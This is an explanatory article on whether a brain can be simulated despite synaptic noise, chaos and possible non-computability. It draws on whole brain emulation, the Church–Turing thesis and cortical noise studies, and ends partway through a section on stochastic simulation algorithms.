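# Can a brain be simulated if it is random or non-computable? What follows for artificial general intelligence and consciousness

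## The argument from brain simulation, and what it means to reproduce a brain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that matches human ability across the full range of intellectual tasks. One argument that AGI is possible is that the human brain already has these abilities, and it is made of matter that obeys physical laws. Computers already simulate matter, as when engineers simulate car crashes and meteorologists simulate the atmosphere. On this argument, a good enough simulation of a brain could do whatever the brain does.

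Critics object to different steps of the argument. Neurons behave partly at random, so a program that follows fixed rules may seem unsuited to copying them. Brain activity never repeats itself exactly, so perhaps nothing could count as a copy. And a few thinkers, most famously the physicist Roger Penrose, hold that human thought involves something no computer can calculate.

### The argument in premises

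1. The human brain is a physical system.
2. A computer can simulate any physical system.
3. Human intelligence is something the brain does.
4. Therefore a computer could have human intelligence.

The step from the third line to the fourth assumes that a simulation of intelligence is itself intelligent. This needs defending, because a simulated pocket calculator really does add but a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have both denied the assumption, on the ground that a system could duplicate all of a person's behaviour and still lack a mind. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), which gives a more careful version of the argument than most, handles the problem by stipulation: it measures intelligence wholly by behaviour and sets aside whether anything goes on inside. That seems fair for AGI, which is a matter of what a system can do, but it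 leaves open whether the simulation would be conscious.

Chalmers claims more than the four-line argument above. He argues that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that interact according to laws; that people will be able to emulate this machine "before long", by which he means within centuries; and that an emulation would be at least as intelligent as an average human. He concludes that human-level AI will arrive unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. This is a forecast, whereas the four-line argument is only about what is possible in principle and would hold even if the simulation needed more memory than anyone could ever build. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) acknowledge in *Whole Brain Emulation*, which laid out brain emulation as a research programme, that the existence of a computation does not make it feasible.

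The argument also does not imply that anyone will reach AGI by copying a brain. Chalmers lists machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming as other routes. The brain is an existence proof, roughly as birds once were for heavier-than-air flight.

The disputes about randomness and computability are mostly about the second premise. Understanding it requires knowing what a computer can do in principle.

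### Turing machines and the halting problem

The standard mathematical model of step-by-step calculation is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given symbol on the tape and a given internal state, what to write, which way to move, and which state to enter next. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can read any other Turing machine's table from the tape and imitate that machine. An ordinary computer is universal apart from its limited memory.

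A function is computable if some Turing machine produces its correct value for every input after finitely many steps. Most functions on the whole numbers are not computable, because one can list all possible programs as first, second, third and so on, but there are too many functions for any such list.

The classic non-computable function takes a program and an input, and returns whether the program will ever stop on that input. Suppose a program H always computed this function correctly. A programmer could then write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program and runs H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D then runs for ever if H outputs yes, and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it therefore runs for ever if H outputs that D stops, and stops if H outputs that D does not. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

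This result rules out only a program that answers correctly for all of the infinitely many cases. A computer can still run any particular program for as many steps as anyone likes, and mathematicians can often prove that a particular program stops. Calling a brain non-computable in this strict sense is therefore a strong claim about an unlimited range of situations, much stronger than the claim that brains are complicated or hard to predict.

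### From procedures to physics

The Church–Turing thesis does not support the second premise, though people often cite it in the premise's defence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* explains, the thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method: a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without insight, and finish in finitely many steps. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did sums for a living, and Turing set out to model that person's work. The thesis does not address whether a thunderstorm or a neuron does anything a Turing machine cannot reproduce. The philosopher Jack Copeland, quoted in Pigliucci (2013), calls it a myth that Turing's paper showed that a universal machine can simulate any machine whatever.

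*Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (Piccinini, 2007) makes the related objection that the Church–Turing thesis does not support arguments that the mind is computational. The simulation argument is compatible with this, because it does not require the brain to be a computer. Meteorologists, for example, simulate the atmosphere without assuming that it computes.

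The second premise needs the physical Church–Turing thesis, the conjecture that a universal computer can simulate every physical process. Two physicists stated versions of it in 1985. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) wrote that "one expects" universal computers to be as powerful as any physical system can be, provided that information in physical systems has a finite density and travels at a finite rate through a space of finitely many dimensions.

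The other, stricter version comes from *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985), which proposed that a universal machine working "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. Quanta Magazine (2015) paraphrased this as the claim that a universal computer should be able to simulate any physical process, which leaves out what Deutsch meant by "perfectly". A computer perfectly simulates a system if, under some program, no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell the two apart. If the system behaves randomly, the computer must give each output with the same probability as the system does, but their outputs need not match on each occasion.

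An ordinary Turing machine cannot simulate even Newtonian physics by this standard. A system with continuously varying quantities has more possible states than a Turing machine has possible inputs, so the machine can only approximate it, though ever more closely. Deutsch took this as a reason to define a universal quantum computer. He argued that, as far as was then known, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system that loses energy to its surroundings. The quantum computer still cannot compute any whole-number function that a Turing machine cannot.

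Deutsch insisted that his principle is empirical. No single experiment could refute it, because infinitely many programs might simulate a supposed counterexample, but experiments can count for or against it by testing the physical theories that obey or violate it, as they do for the conservation of energy. He saw nothing paradoxical in a physical theory that violated the principle. Such a theory might predict, for instance, that a certain device decides whether any given program will stop. If the device wrongly said that a program would never stop, an ordinary computer could reveal the error by running the programs one after another. Nobody has derived the principle from the known laws of physics, which are themselves incomplete because no accepted theory joins quantum mechanics to gravity.

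So the second premise is a conjecture, though a widely held one. But the argument only requires that a computer can simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its abilities, which could be true even if black holes were impossible to simulate. Chalmers points out that AGI might be possible even if brains can't be simulated this way. Penrose holds that the brain relies on non-computable quantum processes, but he still treats it as a physical mechanism, so engineers might be able to build an artificial device that uses the same processes. That device would be AGI without being a computer in Turing's sense.

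### Stochastic, chaotic and non-computable

"Random", "unpredictable" and "non-computable" name separate properties, and a system can have one without the others. Discussions of the brain often use the terms interchangeably.

In a stochastic system, the same starting state can lead to different outcomes, each with some probability. For example, many household smoke alarms contain a speck of radioactive americium. Physics gives the probability that one of its atoms will decay within the next second, and as far as anyone knows, no more exact prediction is possible. Of two identical atoms, one may decay today and the other in a thousand years.

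Weather is a familiar example of chaos, the exponential growth of tiny differences. The rules of a chaotic system may involve no chance. For example, one such rule takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by one minus itself, multiplies the result by four, and repeats. For almost any choice of starting numbers, two that differ by one part in ten billion will give unrelated results after thirty or forty rounds, because the gap roughly doubles each time. Yet the rule is easy to program, and the same starting number always gives the same sequence.

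A frozen program is the nearest everyday example of non-computability. The user wonders whether it will ever finish, but no tool can answer that question for every program, because such a tool would solve the halting problem, which is unsolvable. This result doesn't depend on chance or on sensitivity to small differences.

Randomness and non-computability do overlap in one case. If someone tossed a fair coin forever, the sequence of heads and tails would almost certainly be one that no Turing machine could print, because there are far more sequences than programs. But the rule behind the tosses, an even chance each time, is easy to compute. A program can therefore get the odds right even though it cannot be relied on to match the particular tosses.

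Wolfram describes computational irreducibility, which people also mistake for non-computability. A system is computationally irreducible when the only way to find its future state is to work through every step. His examples are cellular automata, grids of cells that all update by one simple rule. Anyone can find the pattern after a thousand steps by running a thousand steps, but whether the pattern will ever die out can be undecidable. If brains are irreducible, nobody will find a formula that predicts what a person will do next year. The person could still be simulated, because a simulation works step by step anyway.

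### Three standards for a reproduction

Whether a computer can reproduce a brain depends on what counts as success. For example, a woman might order coffee on seven mornings out of ten and tea on the other three, and be more likely to order tea when she has slept badly.

The strictest standard is the same trajectory, meaning the one sequence of states a system actually passes through on a given run. A model of the woman would have to go through the same brain states as she does, moment by moment, and order tea on exactly the mornings when she does. The same distribution requires the same probability of each behaviour in each situation. The model would need to have the same seven in ten chance of ordering coffee, and the same shift towards tea after a bad night. The same competence requires only the same ability at tasks, so a model that can get a drink in a café meets this standard, whatever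 it orders.

Reproducing a brain's exact trajectory does not guarantee reproducing its competence. A recording of one day's brain activity would match that day's trajectory perfectly but could not answer new questions. A model with the right distribution also has the competence, because competence depends on how likely one is to succeed at a task.

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, assume the strict standard, that an emulation will behave identically to the original brain. Sandberg and Bostrom had already explained why this standard is too strict. They define strict simulation as keeping the model's state within a small tolerance of the original's at all times. No chaotic system can meet this definition, because any error in the starting state eventually grows past the tolerance, and even three connected neurons can be chaotic. They suggest instead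 that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model does something the original could have done. This test is close to requiring the same distribution of behaviour, and to Deutsch's definition for random systems.

The softer test seems right for a copy of a particular person. A noisy brain would fail the strict test even against itself. If it were returned to this morning's state, it would follow a different path, but nobody would say it had become someone else's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion for an individual emulation is that its activity resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other, and that it keeps most of the person's memories and skills. This is looser still, and it leaves open how far the copy's probabilities could drift from the original's before it was no longer the same person.

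It is harder to say what a conscious simulation would need. Computational functionalism holds that carrying out the right computation is sufficient for consciousness. On this view, the simulation has to match the brain's internal process, and matching its behaviour might not be enough. Chalmers takes a position of this kind. Searle would say that no simulation is enough, however exact. Neither view gives an obvious reason to require that the simulation follow the same trajectory as the brain.

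AGI seems to need only the same competence as a person. It does not have to share anyone's habits or errors, let alone their sequence of brain states.

### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's report came out of a two-day workshop that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held in May 2007. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes research on brain emulation, says the report compiles the participants' contributions and that a group aims to publish a thoroughly revised version. The plan was to scan a brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run it. Researchers have since simulated the brains of small animals such as the fruit fly with varying completeness, but nobody has emulated a human brain.

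The report uses "emulation" for a model that has all the relevant properties of the original and "simulation" for one that has only some. Which properties are relevant is an open question. The report sets out eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules of information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll, most workshop participants favoured levels 4 to 6. Level 4 tracks when neurons fire and the changing state of their synapses, the junctions between them. Level 5 adds the voltages and ion channels of the cell membrane, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought protein complexes might have to be included, at least at first. The poll is weak evidence because it only recorded the opinions of interested experts.

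Two of the report's stated assumptions matter most here. The first, computability, is that brain activity is either Turing-computable or uncomputable only in ways that make no functional difference to behaviour, so a brain with non-computable physics could still meet it. The second, scale separation, is that at some level of detail the finer workings matter only through their summary effects, as the motion of single electrons does not matter to the logic of a computer chip. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

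The report treats randomness as a minor problem. Some processes in synapses and gene regulation involve so few molecules that single chance events can change their outcome, and the report proposes adding noise of the right strength and pattern to the model. Pseudo-random numbers, which a deterministic program produces and which pass statistical tests of randomness, should be good enough, and a physical random source could supply the noise if they were not. A table of informal estimates in the report rates "true randomness" as very unlikely to be needed. The report's one reservation concerns "hidden variables". If what looks like noise in the brain had some structure that the brain used, a random number generator would not reproduce it.

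## Where randomness in the brain comes from and how networks amplify it

Neurons communicate by spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. A neuron fires a spike when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold. The spike travels down a long fibre, the axon, to the neuron's synapses. There it triggers the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that pushes the next neuron's voltage up or down.

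When experimenters repeat the same stimulus, such as flicking a rat's whisker, neurons in the cortex (the outer layer of the brain) usually respond with different spikes each time. Some of this variation comes from molecules that behave randomly inside the neurons. Some may come from causes the experimenters did not measure, such as the animal's alertness or signals from other parts of the brain. The difference matters for simulation because a programmer can replace noise with random numbers but can't do the same with a signal.

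### Thermal motion and ion channels

Heat keeps the molecules in a cell in constant motion, and they knock against its proteins. Some of these proteins are ion channels, tiny gates in a neuron's membrane that let charged atoms through. Thermal motion opens and shuts each gate at random, with odds that depend on the membrane voltage. Such randomness averages out over large numbers of molecules, so it matters most where a process depends on only a few. If 10,000 channels each have an even chance of being open, the number open at any moment will typically differ from 5,000 by about 50, or 1%. With only ten channels, the typical deviation from five is about 1.6, or 32%.

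Channel noise seems to have little effect on when most cortical neurons fire. When researchers repeatedly inject the same current into the cell body of a neuron in a slice of brain tissue, it responds in much the same way each time. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) takes exceptions to this pattern into account. Some inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, respond irregularly even to a constant current because they amplify their own channel noise. Channel noise can also shift the timing of spikes by up to several milliseconds in long axons.

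### Unreliable synapses

Synapses are much less reliable. They store neurotransmitter in small packets called vesicles, and an arriving spike only gives a vesicle some chance of releasing its contents. Release depends on a chain of events involving too few molecules for the randomness to average out.

The best-known figures are for connections between thick-tufted pyramidal neurons of layer 5, which are large excitatory cells deep in the cortex. Nolte and colleagues report that a single synapse between two of these cells releases transmitter for about 50% of spikes in brain slices. The estimate for the living animal is about 10%, because calcium promotes release and the fluid around neurons in a living brain contains less of it than the fluid in typical slice experiments.

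Two connected neurons usually share several synapses, which partly compensates for release failures. The simulated rat cortex that Nolte and colleagues used has about 36.4 million synapses in 7.8 million connections, or roughly five per connection. If five synapses each release independently with probability p, the chance that all five fail is (1 − p)⁵. When p is 50%, this chance is about 3%, so nearly every spike affects the receiving cell. When p is 10%, it is 59%, so most spikes have no effect on the receiving cell. The other spikes vary in the strength of their effect, because exactly one synapse releases for 33% of spikes and two or more release for 8%.

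This simplified calculation assumes that each synapse has at most one vesicle to release. Some synapses may release several at once, which would make the connection more reliable. The probability of release also changes with use. One spike can make release more likely at the next, but a synapse that has just released its vesicle needs time to replace it.

Synapses sometimes release a vesicle when no spike has arrived. Modellers treat this spontaneous release as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. Each release causes a small change in the receiving neuron's voltage.

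Researchers cannot directly measure release failures at these synapses in a living animal, but they can record whether a spike in one neuron produces a detectable response in another. *Thalamocortical synapses in the cat visual system in vivo* (Sedigh-Sarvestani, Palmer and Contreras, 2019) reports such recordings from 36 pairs of connected neurons in cats. One neuron of each pair was in the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex, and the other was in the visual cortex. On average, 37% of the thalamic spikes produced no detectable response, ranging from 7% to 56% across pairs. A missing response need not be a release failure, because an inhibitory signal that arrives at the same moment can hide a small excitatory one. Still, an influential earlier study of brain slices had described this connection as strong and nearly invariant, and the variability in the living cats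 was almost ten times as large.

Sedigh-Sarvestani and colleagues also argue that unreliable synapses are useful. In their simulations, this variability made cortical neurons fire more, because larger voltage fluctuations carried them over the threshold more often. If this is right, neurons in a brain simulation without synaptic noise would fire too rarely. But the benefit depends on the size of the fluctuations, not on which particular spikes fail.

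### Chaos and the growth law

According to *Spike Timing and Reliability in Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, a 2007 study, a cortical neuron receives several thousand small inputs every second. In a chaotic network, the effect of losing even one input could grow large.

For a chaotic system, the growth of a small difference approximately follows the law

d(t) = d(0) · exp(λt)

Here d(0) is the initial difference between two copies of the system, d(t) is the difference after time t, and λ is a positive number called the Lyapunov exponent. The difference grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, in each period of length 1/λ. If λ were negative, the difference would shrink and the two copies would come to behave alike.

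The law also gives the time for which a prediction stays useful. Suppose a forecaster can tolerate an error of D. The prediction then lasts until d(t) reaches D, which happens at

T = (1/λ) · ln(D / d(0))

Prediction time grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy. If differences grow e-fold every 20 milliseconds, measuring the starting state ten times more accurately (one more decimal digit) extends the prediction by 20 × ln(10), or about 46 milliseconds. Predicting one more second would require almost 22 extra digits, far beyond the precision of any measurement of a neuron.

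The 20 milliseconds are only an illustration, and real rates vary widely. *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a review by the research group AI Impacts, cites experiments on neurons from the guinea pig's inferior olive, a structure in the brainstem, in which differences doubled about every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In recordings of brain waves during epileptic seizures, doubling took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The law also holds only while the difference is small. Neurons' voltages stay within a limited range, so the difference between two copies eventually levels off.

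Noise makes prediction harder still because it constantly adds small differences, which chaos amplifies. Even with perfect knowledge of the starting state, a prediction would be accurate only for a short time.

### A simulated piece of rat cortex

Nolte and colleagues returned a simulated piece of cortex to an earlier state and ran it again, and also switched off the noise in its synapses, neither of which an experimenter can do in a living cortex. They used a computer model that the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland had built from data on two-week-old rats. It represents a small piece of the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, and has 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. The model includes release failure, spontaneous release, random potassium channels in the 1,137 irregularly firing inhibitory neurons, and a weak fluctuating current into every cell. Random number generators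 determine all the chance events.

The team ran the model, saved its complete state, and resumed it twice from that state with different random numbers. They did this for 40 saved states, comparing each neuron's voltage between the two runs. Within 20 milliseconds, the average difference had passed half of its final value, which is the difference between two runs with no shared starting point. Some similarity remained statistically detectable for about 400 milliseconds. The runs diverged at nearly the same speed when the team surrounded the piece of cortex with six others, for a total of about 220,000 neurons.

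They then gave both runs the same random numbers and added a single spike to one neuron in one of the runs, to test whether the network would amplify a small difference by itself. The runs separated more slowly than before but ended up about as far apart. The same happened after a much smaller disturbance, a current of a trillionth of an ampere into every neuron for a tenth of a millisecond. The current changed the timing of spikes in only about 108 neurons on average, mostly by less than 0.05 milliseconds. In the typical run, about a quarter of a second passed before any neuron fired an extra spike or missed one.

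In this test, an extra spike uses up random numbers and changes which ones are available for later spikes, so some of the divergence could have come from the random number generator. The team therefore repeated the test with synapses that don't use random numbers, and the results were similar.

Nolte and colleagues also ran simulations that kept the noise but prevented the network from amplifying it. Each neuron received a recording of the spikes that other neurons had sent it in an earlier run, so a change in one neuron could not affect the rest. The voltages in different runs still diverged quickly, but ended up closer together than in the connected network. When the noise was also turned off, a single extra spike caused only a small, brief disturbance. They conclude that the large differences between runs arise because a chaotic network amplifies the noise of its cells.

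The runs diverge quickly mainly because of release failure at the synapses. When release failure was the only source of noise, the runs diverged almost as fast as with all the sources together. They diverged much more slowly with only the channel noise or only the fluctuating current. The team estimates that any source of noise missing from the model would have to move a neuron's voltage by about one millivolt to make the runs diverge noticeably faster.

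Two runs of the model can differ greatly in when each neuron fires and still have similar overall activity. Over a second, most neurons fired a similar number of times in both runs. A common measure of this variability is the Fano factor, the variance of the number of spikes divided by the average number. It is 1 for a Poisson process and 0 if a neuron fires the same number of spikes on every trial. For most neurons in the model, it was far below 1. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the larger variation in spike counts measured in living animals comes from outside the local circuit.

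More surprisingly, sensory input made some of the model's cortical neurons fire reliably despite the noise. The team fed the model spikes that experimenters had recorded from the thalamus of rats while moving the rats' whiskers. Every run received the same input, although the synapses that delivered it were still noisy. Some cortical neurons fired at almost the same millisecond on each of 30 trials. The direct input from the thalamus was too weak to explain this. The thalamus provides only 7% of the connections onto neurons in layer 4 of the model, and even fewer in the layers below. When the team kept the thalamic input but replaced the signals between cortical neurons with recordings from a run without a stimulus, most neurons lost their reliability. The connections that amplify noise without a stimulus thus seem to spread a reliable response when a stimulus is present.

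These results come from a model and depend on its accuracy. The team used an algorithm to derive the wiring from the shapes and densities of cells, rather than tracing it in an actual brain. The model also leaves out the direct electrical connections between some neurons and the influence of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Real input from the thalamus would vary from trial to trial, so the reliability in the model is an upper bound.

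### Recordings from living animals

*Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) reports that in living rats, one extra spike in a neuron of the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers, causes about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to.

The figure of 28 extra spikes is an estimate based on measurements of single neurons. The researchers injected small pulses of current into these neurons, similar to the current from one synaptic input, and measured how much the pulses changed the chance of firing. They calculated that one incoming spike causes a receiving neuron to fire an extra spike with probability 0.019. A neuron connects to about 1,500 others, and 1,500 × 0.019 is about 28. The uncertainty is plus or minus 13, but even the lower end is well above one, so a small disturbance should grow. If each extra spike caused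 another 28, there would be about 17 million after five rounds. In practice the growth soon stops, because extra spikes from excitatory and inhibitory neurons partly cancel out.

The researchers tested the estimate in a second experiment by making one neuron fire and recording from the neurons around it with a 16-electrode probe. From their earlier result, they had predicted that each nearby neuron's firing rate would rise by an average of 0.04 to 0.08 spikes per second. The actual rise in the first 10 to 20 milliseconds was 0.03 to 0.065 spikes per second, assuming the neurons normally fire about once a second. This agreement is good evidence that cortical networks are sensitive to single spikes. It does not show that the whole network ends up in a different state, because that would require a second run of the same brain without the extra spike.

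London and colleagues calculated that this amplification causes random voltage fluctuations of about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts. A neuron needs a large, sudden rise in voltage to fire at a precise moment despite this noise. A rise fast enough for one-millisecond precision occurred about once every three hours per neuron. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on a rate code, in which the average firing rate of many neurons carries the information and the exact time of each spike does not matter.

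London and colleagues argue that the network's activity stays within bounds, so many different disturbances must lead to overlapping patterns, and nobody could tell from the pattern which spike had caused it. They therefore reject the conclusion that every spike must be important because each has such a large effect. In *Control & Computation in Living Systems* (2025), a University of Cambridge engineering exam that reprints the article, students were asked to judge whether its reasoning about rate coding is sound. The empirical part also has weaknesses, since the rats were under anaesthesia and the researchers acknowledge that fast rises in voltage may be more common in awake animals.

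*Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) reports much more regular activity in awake mice. The mice had learned to locate a pole with a single whisker. During the task, the researchers filmed the whisker at 1,000 frames a second and recorded from 31 neurons in the part of layer 4 that receives signals from it.

Most of the apparent noise in these neurons was a response to the mouse's own movements. When the researchers counted all spikes during the seconds in which the pole was within reach, the neurons looked extremely variable, with an average Fano factor of 6.57. But the mice moved their whiskers differently on every trial, and over 70% of the spikes came shortly after the whisker touched the pole. In 10-millisecond windows after a touch, the Fano factor was only 0.73. It fell to 0.54 when the researchers compared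 only touches of similar speed and force.

Hires and colleagues call these responses almost noiseless, which is stronger than the measurements justify. Because a neuron can't fire half a spike, one that averages half a spike per touch has to fire on some touches and stay silent on others, so its Fano factor can't be lower than 0.5. The neurons came close to this kind of limit. However, a neuron that fired one spike or none on the toss of a fair coin would also have a Fano factor of exactly 0.5. The result shows that these neurons almost never fire several spikes where one is usual. It doesn't show what determines whether a neuron fires one spike or none, which could still be a random synapse.

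The studies by London and Hires conflict less than they seem to. London and colleagues accept that a rapidly changing stimulus can produce precisely timed spikes, and limit their conclusion to slowly changing stimuli and later stages of processing. A whisker hitting a pole is a sudden stimulus, and most signals from the thalamus arrive in layer 4. In layer 5, Hires and colleagues could link only 24% of spikes to touch. The simulation by Nolte and colleagues shows how the same circuit could be chaotic at rest and reliable during a sudden stimulus.

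More recent work has not settled how much the timing of spikes matters. *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* (2021) cites a finding that using the times of the first spikes after a whisker stimulus, rather than the number of spikes, improves decoding of the stimulus by 44%. A 2022 review, *Neural synchrony in cortical networks*, criticises the theoretical case for rate codes, which assumes that a neuron's inputs arrive independently and produce small voltage fluctuations. Recordings from living animals instead show quiet periods and brief, large jumps, as expected if many inputs arrived together. *Temporal response patterns of Layer 4 rat barrel cortex neurons* (2024) still describes the question as under debate. If the brain uses precise timing, a simulation would have to reproduce the relative timing of spikes in different neurons as well as their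 average firing rates.

### Does microscopic randomness reach behaviour?

A random molecular event can change what an animal does only if it changes whether or when some neuron fires, this alters the activity of the network, and the altered activity leads to a different action. There is good evidence that synapses are random enough to affect spikes, and fairly good evidence that networks amplify single spikes. Much less is known about whether the resulting changes in network activity lead to different actions.

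*Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* (Vasquez, Houweling and Tiesinga, 2013) recounts experiments in which rodents learned to report electrical stimulation of their own brains. The animals could detect 10 to 15 spikes added to a single cortical neuron, though unreliably and with slow reactions, so activity in one neuron can sometimes affect behaviour. But the neuron normally fires around once a second, so 10 to 15 spikes in about a fifth of a second is a big disturbance, far larger than a single failed synapse. The animals had also learned to look out for it.

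Vasquez and colleagues ask how a network could be this sensitive to outside stimulation without its own fluctuations growing uncontrollably. They simulated networks of 2,000 simplified neurons. Networks in which neurons with many incoming connections had few outgoing ones, and vice versa, were more stable than otherwise similar networks and could detect stimulation equally well. That the cortex is wired this way is a hypothesis, but the simulations show that a network can respond to small outside signals without being overwhelmed by its internal noise.

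AI Impacts, whose review largely follows a 2003 article by Korn and Faure, asks whether chaos is present at every scale from atoms to whole brains. If it is, thermal and quantum events inside the brain will eventually affect what a person does. If some intermediate scale is not chaotic, the randomness below it could average out there, as the motion of individual air molecules averages out to a steady pressure in a tyre. Behaviour might still be chaotic, but the differences that chaos amplifies would come from outside the brain, for example from what a person happens to see or hear.

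The evidence for chaos in the review is mixed at almost every scale. Single neurons can fire regularly or chaotically, and connecting chaotic neurons sometimes makes them more chaotic and sometimes less. The same tissue can also switch between regular and chaotic activity. When a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds to each flash in the same way. Above that rate only every second response is the same, above twelve only every fourth, and above fifteen the responses become chaotic. In the part of a rabbit's brain that processes smell, activity is normally chaotic but becomes regular when the rabbit smells something it has learned to recognise. For the human brain as a whole, researchers disagree about whether normal brain waves show chaos or noise that resembles it.

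AI Impacts thinks an unbroken chain is likely for at least some important part of the brain in some circumstances, which seems reasonable. A few failed synapses might well change the choice of a person almost equally inclined towards coffee and tea, but it is hard to see how they could make her forget her own name. The review goes further and concludes that nobody could ever completely predict a human brain. That is plausible for the brain's exact trajectory, but many things about people remain predictable, as the review also points out.

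Averaging can also happen in the way a brain represents information. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, a modelling paper from 2011, describes a network whose individual spikes are chaotic while the information it stores is stable. Many different spike patterns represent the same content, so a small disturbance can change the pattern without changing the content. The network also tolerates the kinds of noise found in real neurons. The paper shows only that such a network is possible. If brains work like this, chaos may not stop at any physical scale, but most of it would make no difference to thought or behaviour.

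### Quantum randomness or unmeasured detail

In classical physics, thermal motion seems random only because nobody knows the position and speed of every molecule. Someone who did could predict which vesicle would release. According to the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, some events have no such hidden cause. Molecules obey quantum mechanics, so both kinds of uncertainty may contribute when a synapse fails to transmit a signal, and researchers cannot separate them using recordings of spikes.

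On the standard modern view, the second law of thermodynamics does not forbid measuring and predicting thermal motion. AI Impacts argues that even a superintelligence could not do this, since it could then break the law. The argument relies on Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that watches the molecules in a gas and opens a gate only for the fast ones, so that one side heats up without any work. The modern view is that the demon can make its measurements, but handling the information uses at least as much energy as the demon gains, so the law holds. Still, nobody has any prospect of tracking every molecule in a brain.

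Quantum events affect single cells in at least one part of the nervous system. The rods of the human eye respond to single photons, and absorbing a photon is a quantum event. But the retina seems to send a signal to the brain only after the eye has detected nearly ten photons, which filters out many of these chance events. In an ordinary synapse, quantum effects might only add to the thermal noise. Penrose makes the much stronger claim that the brain uses delicate quantum states for thinking.

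A simulation that only has to get the probabilities right can treat a release probability of 10% the same way whether its source is quantum or thermal. It would matter a great deal if the apparent randomness were an unmeasured signal, which is Sandberg and Bostrom's "hidden variables" reservation. For example, a modeller who had seen only the Fano factor of 6.57 in the mouse experiment might have added a lot of noise to each neuron in layer 4. The simulated neurons would have varied about as much as the real ones but would no longer have responded properly to touch. In layer 5, most spikes had no clear link to the whisker, and Hires and colleagues suspect that much of the irregularity there also comes from inputs they could not observe.

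## How a deterministic computer simulates a random process

A digital computer can imitate a noisy system without predicting it. Turing (1950) made this point in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which proposed the test now named after him. In the test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing accepted that the nervous system is continuous, while a digital computer jumps between separate states, but he argued that the interrogator could not take advantage of the difference. He was answering the objection that such a machine seems unable to mimic a brain, because a small error in measuring an impulse that reaches a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it.

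Turing's example was the differential analyser, an analogue machine that solved equations with continuously moving parts. A digital computer could not predict exactly what answer the analyser would give, but it could give the right sort of answer. If the interrogator asked for the value of π, about 3.1416, the computer could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. He thought the interrogator would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

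This applies the same-distribution standard to a single question. An interrogator who asked for π many times might be able to tell the two apart, because a worn wheel could make a real analyser err in the same direction every time, whereas the computer's answers would scatter around 3.14. To imitate the worn wheel, the computer would have to choose an error once and reuse it.

### One synapse and ten ion channels

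To simulate a random process, a program repeatedly calculates the probability of each possible event from the current state, draws a random number to choose among the events, and updates the state. The random number usually lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, so an event with probability 0.1 happens if the number is below 0.1.

In a simple model, a synapse either has a vesicle ready or is empty. A ready synapse releases its vesicle for 10% of arriving spikes, and an empty one has a 1% chance of refilling in each millisecond. When a spike reaches a ready synapse, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and releases the vesicle if the number is below 0.1. If it draws 0.37, nothing happens. If it draws 0.04 at the next spike, it raises the receiving neuron's voltage by, say, half a millivolt and marks the synapse as empty, so the synapse can't release again until it refills.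 The program then draws a new number for each millisecond and marks the synapse as ready when one falls below 0.01, which takes 100 milliseconds on average.

Most of those refilling draws change nothing. An algorithm that the physicist Daniel Gillespie published in the 1970s for chemical reactions avoids the waste by drawing the time of the next event directly. Take a patch of membrane with ten ion channels, six closed and four open. Suppose each closed channel opens at a rate of 0.1 per millisecond and each open one closes at a rate of 0.2 per millisecond. The total rate R is 6 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.2, or 1.4 events per millisecond. The time until the next event is then

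t = (1/R) · ln(1/u)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. If u is 0.5, the next event comes after about half a millisecond. A second random number decides what the event is: an opening with probability 0.6/1.4, or 43%, and otherwise a closing. If a channel opens, the patch has five closed and five open channels, the total rate becomes 1.5, and the cycle starts again.

Gillespie's algorithm is exact if the rates stay constant between events, meaning that it generates each possible history with the probability the rates imply. In a neuron, the voltage keeps changing the rates, so modellers either recalculate them in short time steps or use a corrected version of the algorithm.

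### A noisy membrane

A neuron receives so many small inputs that modellers often treat them together as one continuous fluctuation. The standard algorithm for this is the Euler–Maruyama method. For a membrane whose voltage V drifts back towards a resting value E, the update is

V(t + Δt) = V(t) + [(E − V(t)) / τ] · Δt + σ · √Δt · z

Here Δt is a short time step, τ sets how slowly the voltage returns to rest, and σ is the strength of the noise. At every step, the program draws a new z from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
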